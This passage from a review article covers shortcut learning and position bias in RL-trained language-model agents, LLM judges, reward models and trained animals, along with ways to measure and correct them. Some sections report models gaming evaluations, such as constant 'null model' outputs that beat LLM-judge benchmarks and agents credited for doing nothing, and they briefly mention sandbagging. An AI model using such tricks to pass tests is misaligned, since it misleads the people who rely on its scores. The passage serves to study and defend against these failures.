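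The tags also differed in meaning, so the researchers swapped them. Search-related tags on the maths questions still did not notably increase code use. Code-related tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, compared with 39.2 points for the web-index tag. So a tag had a strong effect only when the agent had learned the tool and the tag's wording suited that tool.

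The apparent conflict with the results of Mishra and colleagues, whose most capable Qwen models were the least affected, may arise because the two experiments concern different abilities. Skill at solving the maths problems gave a model an alternative to choosing A, so competence at the intended rule may protect against a shortcut. Searching was itself the action that the tag could trigger, and competence at such an action may make the shortcut more likely. Yang and colleagues compared only one tool that the agent learned well with one that it didn't, using a single 7-billion-parameter model and one run per condition, so their explanation needs testing with more tools.

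They also varied how strongly the tag correlated with factual questions. In this test, the tag was an instruction about how to format the final answer.

| Tagged training questions that called for searching | Extra searches on harder maths, in points | Extra searches on grade-school maths, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
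| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappeared somewhere between 80% and 70%. Each level was run only once, so the drop may look sharper than it is. Still, 20% exceptions were not enough to remove this shortcut, while 2% greatly reduced the one in the coin game, so no single level is safe in every case.

#### A penalty on unnecessary calls

The agent kept searching because needless searches did not lower its reward. If all eight answers to a maths question were correct, each earned 1, so GRPO could not favour those without a search. Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. If four of the eight correct answers include one needless search and the other four include none, those with a search earn 0.5 and have an advantage of −1, while those without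 earn 1 and have an advantage of +1.

The penalty reduced the extra searches to 0.3 points or less on both sets of maths questions. With the web-index tag present, accuracy on grade-school maths was 92.8%, almost ten points higher than without the penalty. But the published comparison covers only maths questions, and an agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well on them. To show that the agent had learned when to search, the researchers would also need to report how often it searched on factual questions after training with the penalty.

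### What a passed test rules out

A conflict test can rule out only the shortcuts that give a different answer from the intended rule on its trials. In the star-and-moon example, changing where the shapes appeared exposed a network that relied on location, but a network that counted white pixels would have passed. Detecting that shortcut would have required another test, with large moons and small stars.

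Researchers trained pigeons to match red and green, then tested them with yellow and blue, and the birds did reasonably well. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the birds could have passed by responding to the new colours as if they were the old ones, without any general rule about matching.

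A later experiment trained pigeons with shapes and tested them with colours, which they could not confuse in this way. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* considers the result more convincing evidence of a rule, but *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* objects that pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly anyway, so the birds may have learned the new task during the test. Accuracy on the first few test trials, before rewards can teach the animal much, would be better evidence than an average over whole sessions.

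A learner may also have partly learned the rule. *Avian Visual Cognition* describes pigeons that seemed to learn matching partly by memorizing whole displays and partly by learning the relation between the stimuli. Birds like these would score between chance and their training level on new stimuli, and a pass mark would not show that they had learned in both ways.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a new arrangement can upset an animal that knows the rule. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* notes that pigeons tend to be wary of new things and usually match less accurately at first when the stimuli change. A useful control is an equally unfamiliar trial on which the habit and the rule still agree. For the rat trained with the white card on the left, the experimenter could move both cards a little further apart without swapping them. If the rat does well on that trial and fails only when the cards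 change sides, novelty is unlikely to explain the failure.

Passing a well-controlled test is evidence only of the ability tested. Twelve of the pigeons Urcuioli described learned to match colours and lines with samples on the left and right keys, and then also matched accurately with the sample in the middle. Urcuioli and a colleague then swapped the samples and the choices, so that a bird that had learned to choose a particular line after seeing red now saw the line first and had to choose red. The birds were correct on 49% of these trials, so although they had learned to disregard where the sample appeared, they could not use the same pairs in reverse.

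## Position preferences in language models that answer, judge and score

The models that Mishra and colleagues trained chose A because A had been correct on every training question. Many other language models favour a position that nobody rewarded on purpose. This preference can distort an exam score, a verdict on two other models' answers, or the rewards used to train another model.

### Answering multiple-choice questions

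A tester can measure a model's position preference on a multiple-choice test by running the whole test once with every correct option at A, then once each with every correct option at B, at C and at D. The questions stay the same, so a model with no preference should score about the same each time. The position gap is the model's best score minus its worst.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly wherever the correct option is placed, and picks A on the rest. It scores 100% when the correct option is always at A and 70% when it is always at another letter. On a test with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, it scores 77.5%, the same as it would average by guessing at random on the rest. The preference therefore neither shows in the total score on a balanced test nor distorts it. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found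 the same in practice. Several models did worse when the correct answer was at D, but their scores on the nearly balanced original test were very close to the average of the four runs, one for each position of the correct answer.

Researchers first measured the problem at scale in 2023. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options changed models' performance by 13 to 85%. Chujie Zheng and colleagues traced the preference mainly to the letters that label the options. A model may be more likely to write "A" than "D" whatever the question. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises both results.

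*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the four-position test to newer models, using MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. The models answered either directly or after a prompt to think step by step, with or without five solved examples. The table gives each model's position gap in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
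|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much smaller gaps, but the trend is uneven above the smallest model, which has the largest gap. Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B when both answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap more reliably than increasing model size did. The main exception was GPT-5.2, whose gap rose to 8.1 points when it reasoned step by step and also saw solved examples.

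A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had one of 29.5 points in Arabic but only 2.6 in Chinese. With 1,425 questions per position, chance could explain a gap of a point or two, but not one of 20 or 30.

Li and colleagues also describe models with a long built-in reasoning mode as "nearly immune". They tested this on multiple-choice questions with two DeepSeek models. The mode reduced the gap in DeepSeek-V3.2, but the gap in DeepSeek-V4 was already too small to reduce much.

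#### Letter, place and example

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the option labelled A also comes first, so moving the correct option cannot show whether the model favours the letter or the position. A tester can separate the two by labelling the options D, C, B, A from top to bottom, or by removing the labels.

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined a related task, writing multiple-choice questions, with and without letter labels on the options. With labels, Llama models usually put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and almost every model neglected D. Without labels, the correct answer shifted towards the first position. The letters therefore cannot be the only cause of position preferences, at least in question writing. Anyone who tests a model on questions that another model wrote should shuffle the options first,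 because otherwise a model that always chooses the same position may get more than a quarter of the answers right.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, found that models also copy the positions of correct answers in solved examples. The researchers made 1,000 questions out of random words, gave each one four random options, and randomly marked one option as correct. Knowledge couldn't help with these questions, so a model should score about 25%. Each question followed five solved examples, and when the researchers moved the correct options to one position, they did the same in the examples.

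Some of the 13 models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. The reasoning of models from the GPT-OSS family contained explicit references to the example answers. The five examples worked like a small confounded training set, although the models' weights did not change.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen answer, which a small second model matched to one of the options. Several models fell close to 25%, but others stayed near 50%, so removing the letters did not stop every model from using the examples. On ordinary benchmarks, this method cut the variance between option orders to about a third, but it slightly reduced accuracy and took about 3% more computing time.

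### Judging two answers

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better. Testers can check the judge with an order swap, showing it the same pair twice with the answers in opposite orders. The judge is consistent on that pair if it prefers the same answer both times. If it picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time.

If the better answer comes first in half of 100 pairs, a judge that always prefers the first answer agrees with the answer key on 50 of them. When the answers in each pair are swapped, the judge still picks the first, which is now the other answer, so its consistency is zero. The table compares this judge with other imaginary judges.

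| Judge | Agreement with a balanced key, one order | Same answer preferred in both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the first answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always prefers the longer answer, where length is unrelated to quality | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Knows the better answer in 60% of pairs, otherwise picks the first | 80% | 60% | 60% |

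Consistency when the answers are swapped therefore rules out a position habit but does not show that a judge chooses well. A test also has to put the better answer first in only half of its pairs. RewardBench, a common test for judges, lists the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% if the testing program kept that order.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and randomised the order of the answers on RewardBench. They measured position bias as how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from one half. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen model had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so a developer who only reran the same comparisons would have found it almost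 perfectly reliable despite its position bias.

Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for consistency and found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder test. The researchers had switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the judges might do better in normal use.

#### Why the average can hide flips

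Suppose a judge picks the first slot in both orders on a share f of pairs, and the second slot in both orders on a share s. Its flip rate is f + s, but its overall share of first-slot verdicts is

½ + (f − s)/2.

If f and s are equal, the judge appears unbiased however often it flips.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, report both shares. Four judges compared pairs of summaries of 200 news articles. The summaries were all cut to about a tenth of the article's length, because judges otherwise tended to prefer the longer summary. The prompt showed the article either before or after the two summaries.

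| Judge | Article before: first slot twice | Article before: second slot twice | Article after: first slot twice | Article after: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge more often favoured the summary placed next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly preferred the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after, so a developer who measured the preference with only one of these prompts would predict the wrong direction for the other.

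GPT-OSS-120b flipped on 24% of pairs when the article came last, but chose the first slot 49.5% of the time. Random inconsistency would produce such an even split. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI judges compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. At that rate, two calls on the same pair could disagree up to about 24% of the time. However, Yagubyan varied the order of the answers at random, so part of the disagreement may come from position. A tester can separate position effects from random inconsistency by repeating some comparisons in the same order.

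Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which summary is better. Norman and colleagues found higher flip rates on harder comparisons, which fits this explanation. But in the summary experiment, the pairs on which judges flipped had an average similarity of 0.876, barely higher than the 0.868 for pairs with a consistent verdict. All the summaries may have been too alike for this measure to distinguish the hard pairs.

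A judge's preference can also differ between studies. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 pairs. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model gave 329 order-dependent verdicts on summaries, of which 273 favoured the second slot and 27 the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 such verdicts, of which 794 favoured the second slot and one the first, although Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 0.041 for it on MT-Bench. A published figure is therefore a poor substitute for testing the judge with the answers in both orders, using one's own prompt and material.

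Even a moderate position preference can distort a ranking if the order of the answers never changes. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 20% of pairs regardless of content and judges the rest fairly. If a reference answer always comes first, a candidate model that is just as good will win only 40% of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons will not correct the bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used this fixed order in its main comparisons and acknowledges that a position preference would not average out.

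### Reward models and the policies trained on them

A reward model gives a single answer a numerical score, which a training program can use as the reward. Because it scores each answer alone, it cannot favour one for being presented first or second, but it can still favour answers that name the first option in a list.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way. For each multiple-choice question, they had the model score four replies, each naming a different option, and counted the model as correct if the right reply scored highest. They then moved the correct option through positions A to D. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points, before and after an attempted correction.

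| Reward model | Maths, before | Maths, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, preferred the last option, and the others preferred the first to the last. Another test listed the options in a plain sentence without letters, so a preference for the letter A could not explain the results. In this test, the maths accuracy of Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major ranking of reward models at the time, differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. On MMLU, the difference was only 1.8 points.

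The correction removes information about position from the model's internal activations. The researchers averaged the activations for replies that named an option in a given position and for replies that named one elsewhere. The difference between the averages gives a direction **p**, scaled to length 1, and they replaced each activation **h** with

**h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**.

This worked well for DeBERTa but hardly at all for the Skywork model based on Llama. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

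A policy could learn such a preference through GRPO. Suppose it gives four answers to a question, one for each letter, and the reward model scores them all equally except for a 0.2-point bonus for A. The scores are 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. A bonus of 0.02 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If the reward model instead scores the correct answer much higher than the rest, that answer gets the largest advantage, and the bonus only reduces the penalty for a wrong A. The policy would therefore learn the preference mainly from questions where the reward model does not separate correct answers from wrong ones. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether policies learn it.

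A pairwise judge's preference for one slot is less dangerous in this respect. The training program decides which answer goes in which slot, and if it does so at random, the preference makes the rewards noisier but gives the policy no way to earn more.

### Remedies and their costs

Shuffling the order of the answers takes almost no extra work and prevents a position preference from favouring one model. It does not correct individual verdicts, and it makes differences between models look smaller. If a judge picks the first answer on 30% of pairs regardless of content, a model that should win 70% of comparisons will appear to win 64%.

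Averaging over both orders removes the luck of which answer came first, but doubles the number of calls. Four options have 24 possible orders. Chujie Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, instead estimates a model's preference for each letter from 5% of the questions and corrects the remaining answers, as *SCOPE* (2025) describes. *DIAL* (2026) treats the order as one more quantity to estimate from many comparisons. In the simplest model of this kind,

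log odds that the first answer wins = quality of first − quality of second + order effect.

This cannot rescue a judge that always prefers the first answer, because its verdicts contain nothing about quality.

Another option is to make the second call only when the verdict is likely to flip. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on judges' internal activations, recorded as they read a pair in one order. For all four judges tested, the classifier predicted which verdicts would flip better than a baseline that did not use the activations. This method requires access to the activations, which companies usually do not give outside users.

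A stricter rule accepts a winner only if the judge picks the same one in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. Under this rule, a judge that always picks whichever comes first produces only ties. The rule also yields fewer decisions. In *WARP* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had a tie rate of 46% under such a rule. When judges named a winner, however, they agreed with one another 85–100% of the time.

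Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "equal". With their ordinary prompt, this increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight cases, partly because judges often said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. When judges rated separate qualities, such as informativeness and fluency, allowing "equal" and having them first write an analysis of each summary reduced disagreement by 44–65% compared with doing neither. But the judges then called 51–67% of comparisons equal in both orders and named the same winner in both orders in only 9–29%. Without human ratings, it is unclear how many of those ties were correct.

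#### Rewarding a judge only when it is right in both orders

Developers can also train a judge to reduce its position preference. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual reward as 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, with each order of the two answers scored separately. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tried rewarding the judge only if it was right in both orders.

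Suppose a judge ignores the answers and picks the first with probability p. If the training program scores each order separately and shows both equally often, the expected reward is ½ whatever p is, as in any balanced two-choice task. To be right in both orders, the judge must pick the first answer once and the second answer once, as the better answer moves. The expected reward is then

p(1 − p).

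An always-first judge earns half the reward under the usual rule and none under the stricter one. The reward under the stricter rule is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so training with this rule pushes the judge away from a one-sided habit. A judge that always picks the better answer earns 1.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared several ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the results on pairs of answers with an objectively correct verdict.

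| Judge | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Flips, or ties for separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on each pair in one random order | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders, scored singly | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Rewarded only if right in both | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Trained to score each answer separately | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |

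Showing the judge both orders did not reduce flips on this test. The calculation would predict this, because a position habit still earned half the reward. Changing the reward did reduce flips, but it lowered single-order accuracy by 0.8 points. A developer who compared only single-order accuracy would have chosen the less consistent judge.

The judge that scored each answer separately did best on this test. It cannot favour an answer because of its position, though it can give both answers the same score. Fein and colleagues' results show that separate scoring does not prevent a preference for options listed first within a question. Separate scoring also takes less computing when the judge supplies rewards. Eight answers to one question form 28 pairs, which require 56 calls to judge in both orders, but only eight calls to score separately. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable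 LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training a policy with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with separate scores.

Later projects have adopted parts of J1. *MENLO* (2025) trained judges for 47 languages on both orders of each pair. *MJ1* (2026), a judge for images and text, has one reward for the correct verdict and another for reversing the preference when the answers are swapped. If a program adds two such rewards together, a judge that always picks the first answer never earns the reward for reversing but still earns the reward for correctness half the time, so the sum penalizes the habit less than J1's rule does.

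*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trained a judge with GRPO on both orders of each pair of answers. In 78% of groups, all the sampled verdicts chose the same side, so rewarding correctness alone could not change the judge on those pairs. The training therefore also rewarded the judge for giving each answer a score close to its true value.

### Benchmarks that a constant output can pass

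A model can also ignore the question and give the same answer every time. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted such "null models" to three benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge. One kind of fixed answer, designed to confuse the judge, scored as well as or better than the best genuine models of the time.

| Benchmark | Constant text | Best verified model, October 2024 |
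|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Constant texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A benchmark builder who had tried only those would have wrongly concluded that no fixed output could succeed.

Some newer benchmarks include a fixed or random response as a routine check. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) accepts a headline measure only if a real agent scores higher on it than an agent that does nothing. In its task of converting database programs, an empty submission had outscored the real agent on every headline measure published until then. One of those measures compared the outputs of the original and converted programs and gave full marks when both were empty. The original program produced no output in 11 of the first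 20 cases.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) builds the check into the score:

(model's score − score of an uninformative answer) / (perfect score − score of an uninformative answer).

An uninformative answer then earns 0 and a perfect one earns 1. *CogArena* (2026) gives agents psychology experiments. It ran 100 sessions with a program that pressed random keys, then tightened or replaced three measures that the program had passed too easily and dropped a fourth.

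The practice is not yet universal. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the required summary, and received full credit. Other fixed responses are also worth trying. On τ-bench, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that an agent that printed all the data did slightly better than one that did nothing, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

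## Breaking a habit that has formed

A learner whose position habit earns half of the available reward has little reason to change. Most remedies therefore reduce the reward the habit earns or make the habit harder to perform. Trainers usually begin by changing the order of trials, which needs no new equipment, and try stronger measures if that fails.

Experimenters should check the apparatus first, because it can cause a preference for one side. In *Food and water restriction lead to differential learning behaviors*, Goltstein, Reinert and colleagues (2018) trained mice to lick a left or right spout depending on which striped pattern they saw. The mice sometimes licked one spout more if it was slightly closer to the mouth.

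### Repeating a trial after an error

*Empirical Validation of a Procedure to Correct Position and Stimulus Biases* (Kangas and Branch, 2008) tested correction trials on 15 pigeons learning to match a sample. In this procedure, a trial repeats until the animal chooses correctly. Six pigeons trained for a long time without correction trials. Four did the task briefly, so the researchers could measure their biases, and then began correction trials. The other five had correction trials from the start.

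Most of the six birds without correction eventually became less biased, so waiting can work. With correction, the birds quickly reached near-perfect accuracy and lost their biases, whether for a side or for a particular stimulus. They stayed unbiased in a later version of the task, in which the sample disappeared as the choices appeared. The four birds that the researchers tested first are the most direct evidence that correction can cure a bias, since the five that started with correction show only that it can prevent a lasting one.

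The procedure works against a position habit because the habit stops earning rewards. In a balanced two-choice task, an animal that always goes left gets stuck on the first trial where food is on the right. By then, it will have earned only one reward on average.

However, the animal can get past the repeats without looking at the stimuli. If it changes sides after every error, it always finds food on the repeat. It gets half of the new trials right on the first attempt and the rest on the second, so it earns two rewards for every three presentations, or 67%. Gruber and Thapa found that many rats already tend to do this. A trainer should therefore calculate accuracy from first presentations alone, on which this animal scores 50%.

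A milder version repeats only some trials. In *Speed and accuracy of visual image discrimination by rats*, the rats chose between two photographs. After an error, there was a fixed chance, between 25 and 50%, that the program would put the correct photograph on the side the rat had not just chosen. Otherwise it picked the side at random. If q is the chance of a repeat after any error, an animal that always goes left is correct on half of the trials that follow a reward and on (1 − q)/2 of those that follow an error. Over many trials, its accuracy settles at

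(1 − q)/(2 − q),

while that of an animal that switches after every error settles at

(1 + q)/(2 + q).

| Chance of a repeat after an error | Always left | Switch after every error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 43% | 56% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 67% |

Frequent repeats reduce the reward from a side habit but increase the reward from switching. The rats also had to wait 2 to 8 seconds after an error, which lowered the rewards per minute from both the side habit and switching.

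### Choosing the next side from recent accuracy

Instead of repeating a particular trial, a program can present the neglected side more often. Goltstein and colleagues calculated d, the mouse's accuracy on left trials minus its accuracy on right trials, over the last 20 completed trials. The probability that the next trial would be a left one was

P(left) = (1 − d)/2.

Suppose a mouse has been correct on 9 of 10 left trials and 3 of 10 right trials. Then d is 0.6, so the next trial is a left trial with probability 0.2. Always going left would now earn 20% of the reward, and always going right 80%.

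The researchers limited d to a range from −m to m, so the probability of a left trial never fell below (1 − m)/2. Without a limit, a mouse that always went left would get only right trials, and the program would soon have no left trials from which to calculate the mouse's accuracy. They used this rule during pre-training and for the first five to seven sessions with the patterns. They report that it gradually balanced the animals' preferences, but every mouse trained with it, so it is unclear how much it helped.

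Cho, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, used a rule based on errors. Their mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze and earned a reward for turning towards the side that had shown more visual cues. The probability of a right trial was

P(right) = √e_R / (√e_R + √e_L),

where e_R and e_L are the mouse's error rates on its last 40 right trials and last 40 left trials, with recent trials counting more. The program kept each square root between 0.15 and 0.85.

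| Recent record | P(left) from the difference in accuracy | P(left) from the error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 70% correct on both sides | 50% | 50% |
| 90% correct on the left, 30% on the right | 20% | 27% |
| 95% correct on the left, 85% on the right | 45% | 37% |
| Always left | (1 − m)/2 | 15% |

The two rules give similar results for a mouse with a strong bias, but the error-based rule reacts more strongly when the mouse is accurate, because it depends on the ratio of the error rates. An increase in the error rate from 5% to 15% is a small change in accuracy but triples the number of errors.

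Neither rule corrects every response that ignores the stimulus. *A flexible Python-based touchscreen chamber for operant conditioning* reports that some mice alternate between left and right. These mice are about equally accurate on left and right trials, so both rules keep presenting the two sides equally often.

#### The order of trials becomes a cue

When the program chooses the next trial based on the animal's recent choices, the animal can use those choices to predict the correct side. For instance, a mouse that has been neglecting the right can expect more trials where the right side is correct. If it switches to always going right, it will do better than chance until the program adjusts.

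Cho and colleagues' program had a second step that kept the share of right trials close to the intended one. If recent right trials exceeded that share, the program halved the probability of another, and if they fell short, it raised the probability to (1 + P(right))/2. For a mouse with equal error rates on the two sides, the next trial therefore had a 25% or 75% chance of being a right one, depending on which side had been more common. A mouse that kept a perfect tally could be correct on 75% of trials without seeing any cues. Even a mouse that always chose the side opposite the last correct one would succeed on 62.5% of trials, if we assume for simplicity that the tally weights all trials equally. This may be relevant to the small tendency to switch sides after a reward that Pinto and colleagues found in a similar maze, although they did not show that trial order caused it.

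*The Head-fixed Behaving Rat* warns that bias correction necessarily adds such cues and may weaken the stimulus's control over the animal's responses. It recommends using correction in training and turning it off for the final measurement. Cho and colleagues kept their correction rule on in both the training and test mazes. An analyst of an experiment like theirs would need to check whether trial order could account for part of the animals' accuracy.

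Dog trainers face the same choice when they hide a target odour in one of several positions. According to *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, full randomisation can strengthen a dog's existing preference for one position, because the target may be there often enough by chance. Jezierski and colleagues therefore suggested choosing training positions to suit each dog's weaknesses, and testing with fully random positions only after correcting the bias.

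In *Establishing initial auditory‐visual conditional discriminations and emergence of initial tacts*, a therapist applied a stricter rule to a child with autism, called Colton in the article, who kept choosing the item in the middle. After three consecutive errors at one location, the therapist stopped putting the correct item there until he had made three correct responses without help, so choosing the middle earned nothing. However, if there were three items, a child who only avoided the middle would be correct half the time, so three correct responses are weak evidence that he was attending to the items. The therapist returned to the ordinary procedure for the next set, which also tested whether Colton could manage without the rule.

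### Moving the favoured spout away

If changing the order of trials is not enough, a trainer can make the favoured response harder to perform. *Automating licking bias correction in a two-choice delayed match-to-sample task* describes a setup with two motorised spouts. A mouse smelled two odours, one after the other, then licked one spout if they were the same and the other if they differed. After an error, the chosen spout moved 0.25 mm away and the other moved 0.25 mm closer. After a correct choice, both moved one step back towards reference positions, which the program adjusted to the mouse's bias over the whole session. If the mouse made three errors in a row on trials for one side, the program also raised that side's share of trials by ten percentage points.

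All 11 mice reached 80% correct, after an average of 7.6 sessions. The researchers say this was substantially faster than in an earlier experiment without automatic correction. But they did not train a control group, so other differences between the experiments may explain some of the improvement. Eight of the mice then practised with longer delays between the odours. When the researchers turned correction off for a session after that, accuracy did not fall significantly.

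The article also reports that, over the 20 trials after an adjustment, side bias tended to fall if the spouts were at different distances and rise if they were equally close. This is weaker evidence than it seems that moving the spouts reduces bias, because the spouts were usually uneven when the mouse had just made several errors on one side, and an unusually strong bias is likely to weaken even if no one intervenes. To rule this out, the researchers could have moved the spouts after only half of the errors, chosen at random.

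The results for accuracy were also mixed. Early in training, accuracy was highest when one side was correct on 70% of trials and the other on 30%, but a mouse that always chose the side that was correct more often would score 70% without smelling anything. Midway through training, accuracy was higher when the distances to the spouts differed more, and this remained true on trials where the program had not changed the proportions. Late in training, neither adjustment was reliably associated with better accuracy.

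A closer spout can also act as a cue to the side that has recently been correct. The researchers tested six trained mice with correction off and replaced the odours with clean air. Accuracy fell to about 50% and recovered when the odours returned, so these mice were relying on smell by the end of training. If an experimenter moving spouts by hand does not move one back promptly after the bias has gone, the mouse may develop a bias towards the other side.

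### Forced trials and runs on the neglected side

Some animals try the neglected side too rarely to learn that it is rewarded. One remedy is a forced trial, which offers only the correct option. In *Searching for nothing*, pigeons learned to choose a red or green key based on how long an interval had lasted. The program repeated a trial after each error, and after three errors in a row it showed only the correct key.

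Suppose a bird always chooses the left key when both are lit, and each side is correct equally often. It earns food on the first presentation of a left trial and on the fourth presentation of a right trial, when only the right key is lit. It therefore earns two rewards in five presentations, while a bird that follows the rule earns five. The biased bird learns that the right key can produce food, but it never has to choose that key over the left one.

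A trainer can make the neglected side correct for several trials in a row while leaving the animal free to choose either side. The rats in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* got at most three such trials in a row. *Efficient training approaches for optimizing behavioral performance and reducing head fixation time* describes a procedure for mice choosing between two lanes. The program first made the neglected lane correct more often. If that failed, it made that lane correct five times in a row and continued until the mouse had earned three consecutive rewards there.

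In severe cases, a trainer can devote a whole session to the neglected side. *The Head-fixed Behaving Rat* recommends this for rats that ignore one of two levers. Both levers stay within reach, but the trainer presents only the stimulus for the neglected lever.

Every run of this kind is a short period of confounded training, because always going to the neglected side earns every reward. The longer the run, the more likely the animal is to replace one side habit with the other. The rats with whole sessions on one lever first had to show that they could change levers from session to session. The experimenters then mixed the stimuli at random. A rat that had learned only to stay with the lever that last gave a reward could pass the first stage, but would be correct only about half the time once the stimuli were mixed.

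### Rats that kept their habit after the problem changed

A habit can persist even when the animal has a better response available. In the 1940s, Norman Maier and his colleagues gave rats a problem that had no solution, then changed it to one that did. Waite (1956), in *The reinforcement variable in response fixation*, describes the procedure:

1. A rat on a jumping stand faced a bright window and a dark one. The experimenter locked and unlocked them in an order that rewarded any consistent response half the time at most.
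2. Most rats soon refused to jump, so the experimenter used electric shocks or blasts of air to force them. The rats then developed a fixed response, usually jumping to one side.
3. The experimenter changed the problem so that the dark window always led to a reward and the bright one always led to punishment.

Only about 20% of the rats solved the new problem. The others kept jumping to the same side, although they had learned something about the windows. They became quicker to jump when the dark window was on their preferred side, and slower when the bright one was there.

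Maier believed that each rat had a frustration threshold above which its response became fixed. He and Feldman found that fixed responses became more likely as the number of insoluble trials rose, up to about 160. A threshold would help explain why the rats divided into those that solved the problem and those that persisted, but Waite points out that Maier did not explain how frustration fixed a response.

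The rats may also have kept jumping to one side because doing so earned as much reward as before. If the dark window was on each side equally often, these jumps still succeeded half the time in the soluble problem. The change gave the rats a better option, but correction trials would also have made the old habit less rewarding.

#### Wilcoxon's test of partial reinforcement

In 1952, Wilcoxon argued that the fixed response was an ordinary learned habit that partial reinforcement had made persistent. He trained three groups of rats and counted how many in each group kept a fixed response in the later problem.

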